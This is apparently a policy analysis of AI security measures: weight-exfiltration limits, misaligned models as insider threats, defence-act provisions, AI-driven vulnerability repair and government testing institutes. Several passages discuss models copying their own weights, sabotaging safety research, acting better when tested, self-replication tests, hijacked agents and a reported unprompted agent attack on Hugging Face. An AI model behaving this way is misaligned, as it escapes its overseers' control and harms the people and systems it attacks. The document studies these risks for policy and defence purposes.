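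The draft also limits how fast data can leave an enclave, which works because models are so large. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte. A connection that carries a gigabyte a second could send them in about 17 minutes. At 100 kilobytes a second, the same copy would take 116 days, giving the laboratory much longer to notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) similarly aims to stretch covert copying from minutes or hours to days or years.

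Limiting outgoing data suits both camps particularly well, because it delays the copying of model weights equally whether a spy or a model starts it. But RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about it. Some said a laboratory could do it without much inconvenience, while others thought the limits would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate use. The disagreement is easier to understand for a public service, which must send out enough data to answer millions of customers, than for a model used only inside the laboratory.

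### A model that already works inside

Thiergart and colleagues describe misaligned models, which have aims their developers didn't intend, as "a distinct form of insider threat". They expect most defences against foreign states to help against such models too. The first draft contains no measures designed specifically for misaligned models, although later versions probably will.

This gap matters because the draft is mainly meant for laboratories close to automating AI research, where the model would write code and run experiments inside the security perimeter meant to keep spies out. The draft does require the model's experiments to run in confined areas outside the weight enclaves, which would make the weights harder to copy.

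Other protections carry over less well to models. An investigator can interview a job applicant's former colleagues, but a model has no such history to check. A laboratory can limit access to a few dozen employees while running thousands of copies of one model. And a rule requiring two approvals offers little protection if both come from copies of the same model, or if the human approver can't understand the action the model proposes.

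A model could also do harm inside the laboratory by sabotaging safety research or hiding flaws in the next model, and a laboratory concerned only with theft could miss both. Loss-of-control advocates therefore have reason to ask for narrow permissions, records of everything the model does, independent monitoring and a reliable way to stop it. Hawks should want some of this too, since a foreign state could tamper with a model to make it commit sabotage.

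Under the draft, the building standards a laboratory should follow depend on whether it wants to prevent only the theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also sabotage, the theft of research ideas and "autonomy threats". A laboratory short of money could choose the narrower standards. That would satisfy a hawk who worries mainly about stolen weights, but would leave out much of what loss-of-control advocates want.

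### Security rules in the defence acts

The American government has made security rules mainly for AI that the Pentagon uses or buys. Section 1512 of the 2026 NDAA, which became law on 18 December 2025, gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to write a security policy for its own AI, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) explains that the policy must deal with threats such as tampering, data leaks and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions.

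Section 1513 of the FY2026 NDAA applies to AI companies through their Pentagon contracts. *CMMC for AI*, a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that the Pentagon must create a framework for the physical and digital security of the AI it acquires, including model weights. It must then add the framework to its contracting rules and to the cybersecurity certification scheme that contractors already follow. The framework must cover insider threats, but the Pentagon must also weigh each requirement's cost against its benefit, as AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* notes.

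Both camps found something to like in these sections. Apollo Research, best known for testing whether AI models deceive people, wrote a guide to them. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, includes section 1513. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, sees AI security as one safety subject on which Congress and the Pentagon appear to agree, but doubts that the Pentagon will be as safety-minded in carrying out the act's separate framework for assessing AI models.

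Section 1513 doesn't apply to laboratories without a Pentagon contract. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have set cybersecurity standards for developers of the most advanced models, with penalties for breaking them, but it didn't become law.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed a reporting duty that comes closer to covering both threats. Her *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced on 2 June, would give Pentagon contractors that develop or supply advanced models 72 hours to report stolen weights or a model's attempt to copy its own weights. They would have seven days to report other worrying model behaviour, such as deception or unauthorised action. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees in Congress.

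Section 1501 of a House subcommittee's draft of the 2027 NDAA, published by the House Armed Services Committee, also included a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Section 1512 was about deploying AI models rapidly. On 4 December it was still unclear whether either reporting proposal would become law that year.

Outside the Pentagon, official help for laboratories is voluntary. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, also signed on 2 June, lets developers give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. It explicitly creates no licensing requirement, according to Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report* (2026). The order also sets up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, which may help laboratories indirectly. Nevo wants much more help, including quarterly attacks by NSA, military and CIA teams to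 test how well laboratories defend themselves.

### What the highest level would cost

Laboratories pay for most of their own security, and Nevo gives two reasons to expect them to spend too little. A hidden flaw planted by a foreign state for use in wartime wouldn't reduce a laboratory's peacetime profits. And a laboratory that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't.

For the highest level, Nevo proposes data centres that the government would own and run in partnership with companies, as it does with the national laboratories. He puts the price at "tens of billions" of dollars. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that an ordinary one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, so much of Nevo's figure could cover the data centre itself. He doesn't say how much would pay for security, which Congress would need to know before deciding whether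 the protection was worth buying.

Delay could also be expensive. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost its owner more than $500 million over the centre's lifetime. If that cost rises in proportion to size, a year's delay at a one-gigawatt site would cost over $5 billion, and three months about $1.3 billion. Carnegie studied delays from permits and grid connections, but a long search for secure components would also keep a building idle.

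There seems to be no good estimate of how much SL5 would slow research. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration. Thiergart and colleagues warn that their limits on moving data might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, treats preserving productivity and national competitiveness as a requirement for SL5.

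An invented example shows why the size of the slowdown matters to a hawk. Suppose an American laboratory is six months ahead of its Chinese rival, and tight security would slow its research by 10 per cent. Over two years, the slowdown would shorten its lead by 2.4 months, while a theft would eliminate the lead. If the security always works, it protects the lead on balance only when the chance of theft without it is above 40 per cent over those two years. A 25 per cent slowdown would use up the whole lead, so the security would leave the laboratory no further ahead even if theft were otherwise certain. A loss-of-control advocate might gladly accept either slowdown, and both camps would also consider the other harm a thief could do.

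Nevo and the Task Force try to avoid this choice by preparing now and deciding later. The Task Force wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Nevo says developing the tools doesn't slow AI by itself, which seems right. But the camps would still have to agree on when to use them, and a laboratory in a close race will be tempted to wait.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

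Hawks want few people to know how a laboratory protects its models. At SL4, RAND recommends treating these details as sensitive and prioritising leak prevention over the organisation's other goals. Loss-of-control advocates have reason to worry that the same secrecy will hide a dangerous model. In August 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while legislators attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" approach. Executive Order 14409 also uses classified tests to decide which models qualify for early government access, so the public can't check whether officials have overlooked a model that should qualify.

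The hawks' best argument is that every outside tester is another person who might steal the weights or let someone else in. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens.

Loss-of-control advocates can reply that most testers don't need the weights, because they can question a model through a restricted interface that makes copying the weights difficult. RAND already recommends such an interface for a laboratory's own staff. This answer is convincing for tests of how a model behaves, but less so for research on its inner workings, which requires direct access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues would allow such research only inside an enclave, so outside researchers would probably need the same vetting as employees.

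The two sides could settle for confidential oversight. Gillibrand's bill would protect trade secrets and details of vulnerabilities, but Congress would still learn about serious incidents. Most hawks would probably accept that. Loss-of-control advocates who want the public to decide how much risk to accept would object, because the public might never hear about a model that had tried to escape.

### Whether a safe lead encourages racing

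Better security could make a race more attractive, because a company has more reason to pursue a lead that it can keep. Suppose a lead is worth 100 to a company and winning it costs 50. If a rival has a 60 per cent chance of stealing the result and making the lead worthless, the effort brings in 40 on average, which is less than it costs. If security cuts the chance of theft to 10 per cent, the average rises to 90 and racing becomes profitable. The rival may also invest more in a model of its own, because it is less able to wait and steal the result.

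People who want to slow AI down can also favour security. A laboratory that pauses to make its model safer needs to know that nobody will steal the existing version and continue developing it. A treaty limiting dangerous models would also achieve little if anyone could steal one. Hawks can add that theft keeps a race going, because it brings a second competitor level with the leader and leaves neither with time to spare.

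The hawks' reply seems stronger when theft is likely and the leader is willing to slow down than when the leader intends to use its whole lead to go faster. *Superintelligence Strategy* also warns that a state that can't steal a rival's model may sabotage it instead. Loss-of-control advocates could therefore support stronger security but ask for a commitment in return, such as extra safety testing whenever a laboratory is well ahead. None of the security provisions in the 2026 NDAA includes such a commitment.

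### Whether the rules favour large companies

Many security costs are much the same whatever a company's size. If an isolated network and a vetting office cost $200 million a year, they take 1 per cent of a $20 billion budget but 20 per cent of a $1 billion one. A rule requiring both of every company could leave the market to a few companies. Some loss-of-control advocates might welcome that, but others would fear concentrating so much power. Hawks are divided too, since many see competition among American companies as an advantage over China.

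Supporters of strict security have a good answer, which is to apply it only to models dangerous enough to need it. RAND excludes models whose weights aren't critical to protect, and the SL5 draft covers only models above a capability threshold. A company that can afford to train such a model can probably afford to guard it. The threshold would need regular revision, though, because training a model of a given ability tends to get cheaper.

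Small companies may still object to who sets the threshold. The SL5 draft lets each laboratory decide which of its models need protection, but a government that adopted the standard might ask the largest companies where to draw the line. The draft's acknowledgments include the security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic and executives of several firms that sell secure computing or security testing. These executives know the subject well, but like Yandle's bootleggers, they could also profit from the rules.

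Public money could ease the burden. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes section 1626, which would give grants to small businesses seeking the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification. If the government builds SL5 data centres, it could also rent space in them to smaller developers. It would have to decide who gets the space, and in a shortage the largest laboratories would have a strong claim because their models would probably be the most worth stealing.

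## Repairing critical software after Claude Mythos

The security of AI laboratories, hospitals, banks and power stations depends partly on software that other people wrote. Nearly all software contains flaws, some of which let an intruder steal data or take control of a machine. Finding the serious ones used to take skills that few people had. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), one had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security, and another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

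Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public and gave access to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. National-security hawks and loss-of-control advocates both have reason to want these repairs, because the same patch keeps out both Chinese intelligence officers and rogue AIs.

### Why repair time decides who gains

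An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, a way to use the flaw to break in. AI makes both easier. Defenders can also use AI to search their own code for flaws before they publish it. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone writes a patch and they install it.

People who find a flaw in someone else's software usually keep the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes first. Users who have not updated by then are still exposed. When it launched Mythos Preview, Anthropic said the model could also write exploits for flaws that were known but not yet widely patched.

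An invented example shows how much repair time matters. Suppose a defender finds a flaw today, and attackers don't yet know about it but have the same chance of finding it each day. The table gives the chance that they find it before users have installed a patch.

| Average time attackers need to find the flaw | Patch installed after 120 days | Patch installed after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 15% | 2% |
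| 60 days | 86% | 21% |

If AI cuts the attackers' search from two years to 60 days and repairs stay slow, the chance of an attack rises from 15 to 86 per cent. With quick repairs, it rises only to 21 per cent. Anthropic expects defenders to gain in the long run, because developers will catch flaws before releasing new software, but it considers the months or years before then dangerous.

### The British tests

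The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had taken over the whole network. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

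AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts per version, luck could explain much of the difference. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, involving industrial equipment, that no model had completed before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the first network in 3 of 10 attempts, so Anthropic's lead was already small.

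These simulations were easier than most real attacks because the model started with access to the network, no one defended the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks. That is still worrying, because a rural hospital or a local water company may well have such a network.

AISI had also told the model to attack, so the results are good evidence of what a malicious user could do. They don't show whether a model would attack without instructions, as OpenAI's agents later did when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

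### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its repair programme Project Glasswing. Eleven organisations joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse). More than 40 others also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

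In a progress report on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems and rated 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

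Open-source projects were much slower to make repairs, because many depend on volunteers. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers, already flooded with poor AI-written bug reports, asked Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its open-source work. The table gives the figures for 2 November, covering flaws of every severity.

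| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, or about 12 per cent. Even if all those patches came after the April launch, that is only about 21 a week. At that pace, the other 4,458 flaws would take four years to patch, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The true backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic doesn't hear about every patch and some of the 3,225 reports it sent without outside review will be false alarms. But a patch counts as soon as the maintainer releases it, even if few users have installed it.

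Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the programme, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so these are mainly very large operators and their suppliers. In October Anthropic moved the existing partners into a new scheme with three levels of access, open to security professionals who qualify.

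### How much of this was new

The outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the flaws they reviewed, which is good evidence that most are real, even though Anthropic hired the firms. They agreed less often with Mythos Preview's severity ratings. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated as serious and agreed with that rating for 1,094 of them, or 62 per cent.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the American security expert Bruce Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He also complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details.

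Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, mostly of writing exploits, and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the previous trend. The margin of error runs from 3 to 13 months, so the model was clearly ahead of the trend. Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos was better at finding flaws, because Project Glasswing also funded far more searching.

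Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a tougher test for Mythos Preview because other AI tools had already searched its code. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, although recognising a known flaw may be easier than discovering it.

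Epoch AI (2026) found that 21 major software organisations published more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws in June as in the record month before the Mythos announcement. The increase also reflects more people looking for flaws.

If older models can find many of the same flaws, keeping Mythos from the public protects less than Anthropic suggested at launch, though it still denies attackers a model that is better at writing exploits. The case for faster repairs also becomes stronger, because attackers may already have the tools to find the flaws.

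Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but secrecy can leave other defenders exposed. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, argued in May that no organisation should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent dangers (Quartz, 2026). For example, a hospital supplier that finds a flaw in a shared component should be able to tell other suppliers that use it.

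### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the day Anthropic announced its June expansion. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave most agencies 30 days to act. The Pentagon had to give priority to defending its own networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian cyber-defence agency, had to do the same for civilian departments. CISA also had to help local governments, rural hospitals, small banks and utilities obtain defensive tools, including the most advanced AI models where appropriate.

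The order put the Treasury in charge of forming the clearinghouse for software flaws, working with CISA and the NSA. Companies may join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to stop participants duplicating each other's searches, confirm that flaws are real and coordinate the patches. The policy writer Anton Leicht says that small banks' worries about cyberattacks had drawn in the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which may explain why his department was put in charge.

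The NSA, which both spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, has the most important role in deciding which AI models the order covers. It helps design the classified test of cyber ability, and its director sets the threshold after consulting other officials, including CISA's director. Developers can offer the government 30 days of early access to a covered model before it goes to other trusted partners, which the government helps select. Companies had objected to a longer review period because it would delay their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

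Hawks get most of what they want from the order, which promises to strengthen American AI dominance and protect American inventions from theft by adversaries. Loss-of-control advocates get better-defended networks and early government review of powerful models. But the test covers only cyber ability, so a model that deceived its developers or resisted shutdown would not qualify for review unless it was also good at hacking. The order directs prosecutors to pursue anyone who uses AI to break into computers, but it doesn't address an agent that breaks in without being told to.

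The order also does less for repairs than it could. It directs the White House budget office to look for existing grant money for developers of AI that detects flaws, though detection already costs less than repair. Grants for overworked open-source maintainers would do more to reduce the repair backlog, and Anthropic's $4 million in donations is small compared with the work its reports have created.

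### Cooperation despite disputes over access

Anthropic and the administration have worked together on cyber defence while disagreeing about who may use Anthropic's models. Anthropic says it planned the June expansion after several weeks of close work with the government and others. But Leicht, in *Locked Down*, reports that officials once stopped Anthropic from widening access. They also used export controls to take Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, off the market when they felt left out of the decision to release it. Anthropic's statement on the export-control directive says it suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

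Leicht thinks this was an overreaction. The administration did accept Fable 5's release after difficult negotiations, in which Anthropic had to demonstrate the filters that make the model refuse dangerous requests.

Cooperation probably survived because the government and Anthropic needed each other. The government wanted to protect networks that depend on private software, and Anthropic had the model and was already working with many of the companies that write that software. Anthropic needed the government's goodwill to release anything new. The quarrel posed little risk to the repairs, because a maintainer who has received a report can write the patch without government permission.

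### Whether spy agencies will let flaws be repaired

An intelligence agency can use a secret flaw to spy on a foreign government, and it loses that access when someone patches the flaw. The NSA therefore has a conflict of interest in the clearinghouse. The order requires the clearinghouse to coordinate and prioritise repairs, but it doesn't require the NSA to report every flaw it finds, and it sets no deadline for reporting. Officials could put a flaw they were using at the bottom of the repair list.

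The danger is smaller for flaws that companies find themselves than for flaws the NSA finds first, since Microsoft, for example, can patch Windows whether or not the NSA approves. Early access to a powerful model could help the NSA find more flaws first.

Hawks also have a new reason to prefer repairs when flaws are easier to find. Under the assumptions in the earlier example, if rivals need two years on average to find a flaw, they have a 39 per cent chance of finding it within a year. If they need 60 days on average, they are almost certain to find it in that time. An American agency that keeps such a flaw secret is therefore likely to leave American hospitals open to Chinese hackers, in return for an advantage that may last only a couple of months.

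This may not persuade the agencies to give up the software flaws they hold. If AI makes lost flaws easy to replace, the agencies might collect more and use them faster. They also have little reason to repair software used mainly in China. A loss-of-control advocate would still want those repairs, because a rogue AI could take over Chinese computers and use them to attack everyone else. The two camps therefore disagree about what to repair, even though both would say they support fixing software.

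A public record could make it harder to hide delays in reporting flaws. Anthropic already publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, 7,349 of them by November. Nobody can read the flaw from its fingerprint, but when Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can check that they match. If the clearinghouse published dated fingerprints too, Congress could count how many flaws had gone unreported for more than 90 days without learning what they were. Agencies could still leave a flaw off the record, so inspectors with security clearances would have to check it for omissions.

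### Who pays for cyber defence

The administration has given CISA more to do while trying to shrink it. The agency had about 3,732 funded positions in 2025. Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1,000 positions* (2025) reported that the administration wanted to reduce that number to 2,649 in 2026 and cut the budget by nearly $500 million. A House panel preferred a cut of $134 million, leaving $2.7 billion, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Softens CISA Budget Cut to 4.6%*.

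For 2027 the administration proposed cutting $386 million and 867 positions, which would leave 2,865 positions, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The starting point was again 3,732, so the cuts proposed for 2026 don't seem to have reduced the official number of positions.

Nearly 1,000 CISA staff, almost a third of the workforce, had left or been removed from active service by mid-2025, according to a letter from House Democrats published by Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026). In March 2026 the agency's acting director announced plans to hire more than 300 people, and in June the homeland security secretary promised to rebuild the agency over about a year once it had a new director. The Democrats said these plans were hard to reconcile with a budget that would remove almost 900 positions, and they asked the government's auditors to investigate.

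Even the size of the proposed cut for 2027 is uncertain. CyberScoop (2026) found a cut of $707 million in one budget document and $361 million in another, possibly because the documents used different starting points. Congress had not passed any of the regular spending bills for 2027 when the financial year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026).

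Some of the proposed cuts have little to do with cyber defence. Of the 867 positions, 301 were already vacant and 223 belonged to a chemical-safety programme whose legal authority had lapsed. The plan would also add 53 coordinators to work with the states. But the cuts would fall heavily on the people who help small organisations. CISA would lose 71 of the field advisers who work with local governments and utilities. Its specialists also try to break into organisations' networks to find weaknesses, and they would carry out about 240 fewer of these tests a year, a cut of roughly 60 per cent.

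Dropping those tests would save $19.3 million, or about $80,000 per test. The House's defence policy bill for 2027 would authorise $1.15 trillion, according to MeriTalk. That averages about $131 million an hour, so the tests cost about as much as nine minutes of defence spending, and the whole $386 million cut equals about three hours. Congress couldn't simply move money from defence to CISA, because it funds CISA, like the export-control bureau, through a separate spending bill. But the comparison suggests that the cuts reflect priorities more than a shortage of money.

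Legislators' other choices also suggest that a hawk can sincerely support cyber defence and still vote for missile defence first. In November, Senate appropriators proposed $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile-defence system and $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Each sum is more than twice the $2.7 billion that the House panel approved for all of CISA in 2026.

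Hospitals, small banks and water utilities will have to pay for much of their own protection. Using the AI may not be their biggest expense. Once Anthropic's free credits run out, Mythos Preview costs $25 for every million tokens it reads and $125 for every million it writes. AISI allowed the model up to 100 million tokens in each simulated attack. At those prices, that many tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, which many small hospitals could afford once a year.

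Small water utilities would struggle to pay someone to act on what advanced AI finds. A utility typically buys its software, so it has to wait for the supplier's patch and then install it without interrupting the water supply. Few small utilities have a security specialist to do this, and CISA offers free advice and testing to those that don't. The order tells CISA to give these utilities access to advanced AI, but provides no new money for the staff who would use it.

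### Leicht's warning about concentrated control

Leicht argues that each step the government takes against dangerous AI, even a sensible one, gives it more control over the technology. Under Executive Order 14409 the NSA decides which models matter and can be among the first to see them. The scheme is voluntary, but an official worried about a model can ask for a little more time, and few companies will dare to refuse. Classified tests also strengthen the intelligence agencies' claim to run AI policy, because few outsiders can see the evidence.

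He also thinks this control could last. Governments failed to stop the spread of printing or, in the 1990s, to keep strong encryption to themselves. But AI depends on huge data centres and scarce chips, which are much easier to control. A government with the best AI could also use it to watch chip production and anyone trying to catch up.

Leicht sees the beginnings of a different coalition in this. People who want AI to develop quickly and openly already distrust government control. Loss-of-control advocates may come to share that distrust, because a secretive security agency could shut them out and ignore risks it found inconvenient. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research examined what went wrong at OpenAI. Many safety researchers would have been less happy for an intelligence agency to do that job. On this question, loss-of-control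 advocates could end up opposing the hawks who support them on chips and laboratory security.

The best reply, which Leicht accepts, is that openly releasing a model like Mythos is dangerous. Anyone can retrain an openly released model to remove its restrictions. If a company had openly released such a model in November, attackers everywhere could have used it while more than 4,000 reported flaws in open-source software were still unpatched. Anthropic said in May that no company had strong enough safeguards to release one safely.

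This is a good argument for restricting access temporarily, but a weaker one for permanent control. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the restrictions mainly give maintainers time to make repairs. The order doesn't tie the restrictions to the progress of those repairs, so officials could keep restricting a model long after maintainers had patched the flaws it was good at finding, or allow its release while the queue of repairs was still growing.

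Leicht doesn't expect to stop the government from taking more control, so he looks for ways to divide that control. He wants Congress to pass a basic AI law soon, independent experts to test models, and civilian agencies to keep making some of the decisions. CISA is one of the few civilian agencies with a formal role in the order. If it keeps losing staff, it will have fewer experts who can challenge the NSA's judgement about which models are dangerous or which flaws can be fixed later.

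## Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States

A civilian agency can challenge the NSA's judgement about a dangerous model only if its own experts can test the model. In November 2023 Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute with such experts. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. Hawks are more willing to fund security than AI safety, but loss-of-control advocates benefit only if the money also supports research on AI systems that act against human intentions.

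### Dropping the word "safety"

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the institute's new name in Munich and called it "the logical next step". According to Startups Magazine's *UK’s AI Security Institute to protect against AI risks to national security*, AISI would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, fraud and weapons development, and would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It would not cover bias or freedom of speech.

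The Center for AI Policy, an American group, objected in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that every harm on the new list had a clear perpetrator. "Security" usually implies an attacker, so it is a narrower term than "safety", which covers harm in general. The group worried that AISI would neglect systems that fail or resist shutdown without anyone misusing them. It compared this to checking an aircraft's pilot but not the aircraft.

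Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, was more combative, complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation and promising that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". Most of the tasks he then gave CAISI concerned national security. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that CAISI would test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, look for back doors in foreign AI, and help companies write voluntary standards.

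Much of the American institute's work continued under CAISI, which stayed inside NIST and still relied on voluntary testing agreements with developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to make CAISI permanent, said in January 2026 that the old and new bodies had "many of the same functions", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

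### What each camp learns from a test

Many tests of what a model can do are useful to both camps. When AISI had Claude Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network, it was measuring a skill that either Chinese hackers or a rogue AI could use. If a model fails such a test even when the testers try hard to help it succeed, both camps have somewhat less reason to worry.

If the model succeeds, a hawk will ask who can get hold of it and whether its restrictions would stop an enemy from using it. A loss-of-control advocate will also ask what it does when nobody has asked for anything harmful. The table shows roughly how useful different tests are to each camp.

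| Test | Use to hawks | Use to loss-of-control advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over a simulated network | Shows what enemy hackers could do with the model | Shows what the model could do against its operators |
| Answering questions about dangerous biology | Shows what terrorists could learn | Shows whether the model knows enough to plan an attack itself |
| Getting round a model's restrictions with trick requests | Shows how easily an enemy could misuse it | Limited, because a person starts the harm |
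| Repeating Chinese propaganda | Shows how a Chinese model could influence its users | Very little |
| Copying itself to another computer | Shows another way for weights to leave a laboratory | Shows whether developers could lose the ability to switch it off |
| Causing harm without instructions | Shows whether the armed forces could rely on it | Shows how likely it is to misuse its abilities |

Testing whether a model causes harm without being told to can be expensive, because such harm may be rare. One success is enough to show that a model can break into a network. But if a model attacked something unprompted in one task out of every 1,000, ten trials would have only a 1 per cent chance of catching it, and testers would need about 3,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance. If each trial used as many tokens as AISI allowed in its simulated attacks, 3,000 trials would cost between $7.5 million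 and $37.5 million at Mythos Preview's prices.

Many behavioural tests are much shorter than that, and developers may give the institutes free access. Even so, an institute with little money has a reason to test skills first. Extra trials also wouldn't help if the model recognised it was being tested and behaved better as a result.

### Research before and after the new names

Both institutes did a lot of security work before they changed their names. In late 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 on biology, hacking and software development. AISI was also studying loss of control. In January 2025 its researchers and colleagues at Redwood Research published *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, which outlines how a company could argue that an AI agent it uses internally would not be able to leak sensitive information.

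This work continued under the new name. In April 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself and keep running, such as obtaining money and computing power, stealing its own weights and surviving on another computer. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 types of task. AISI's researchers concluded that no model they tested could yet replicate itself in a way that posed a credible threat. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund with contributions from other governments, charities and companies.

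The Center for AI Policy's fear was therefore mistaken about AISI's research, at least in the first few months. It seems closer to the truth about CAISI's published work. CAISI's best-known publication, from autumn 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

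- The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its restrictions, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.
- Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.
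- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party claims.

Lutnick said the results showed that "American AI dominates". A national-security hawk could cite all four findings. The hijacking result should also interest loss-of-control advocates, since a rogue AI could take over poorly protected agents as easily as a criminal could. But none of the four shows whether a model would deceive its operators or resist being switched off.

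CAISI has people who could study those questions. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Outsiders can't tell how much of CAISI's recent work deals with loss of control, because in June 2026 the government stopped it from publishing its assessments.

### Budgets and staff

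The American institute, CAISI, received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a further $10 million from a federal technology fund. Agencies usually have to repay such money within five years. By November 2025, NIST had received almost 60 per cent of it, and 20 per cent had already been repaid. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting half the loan.

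Egan and colleagues estimate that each employee would cost $342,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 29 people and no computing power. They propose $59.2 million a year instead:

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 100 staff | $34.2 million |
| Contracts, grants, events and travel | $20 million |
| Computing power | $5 million |

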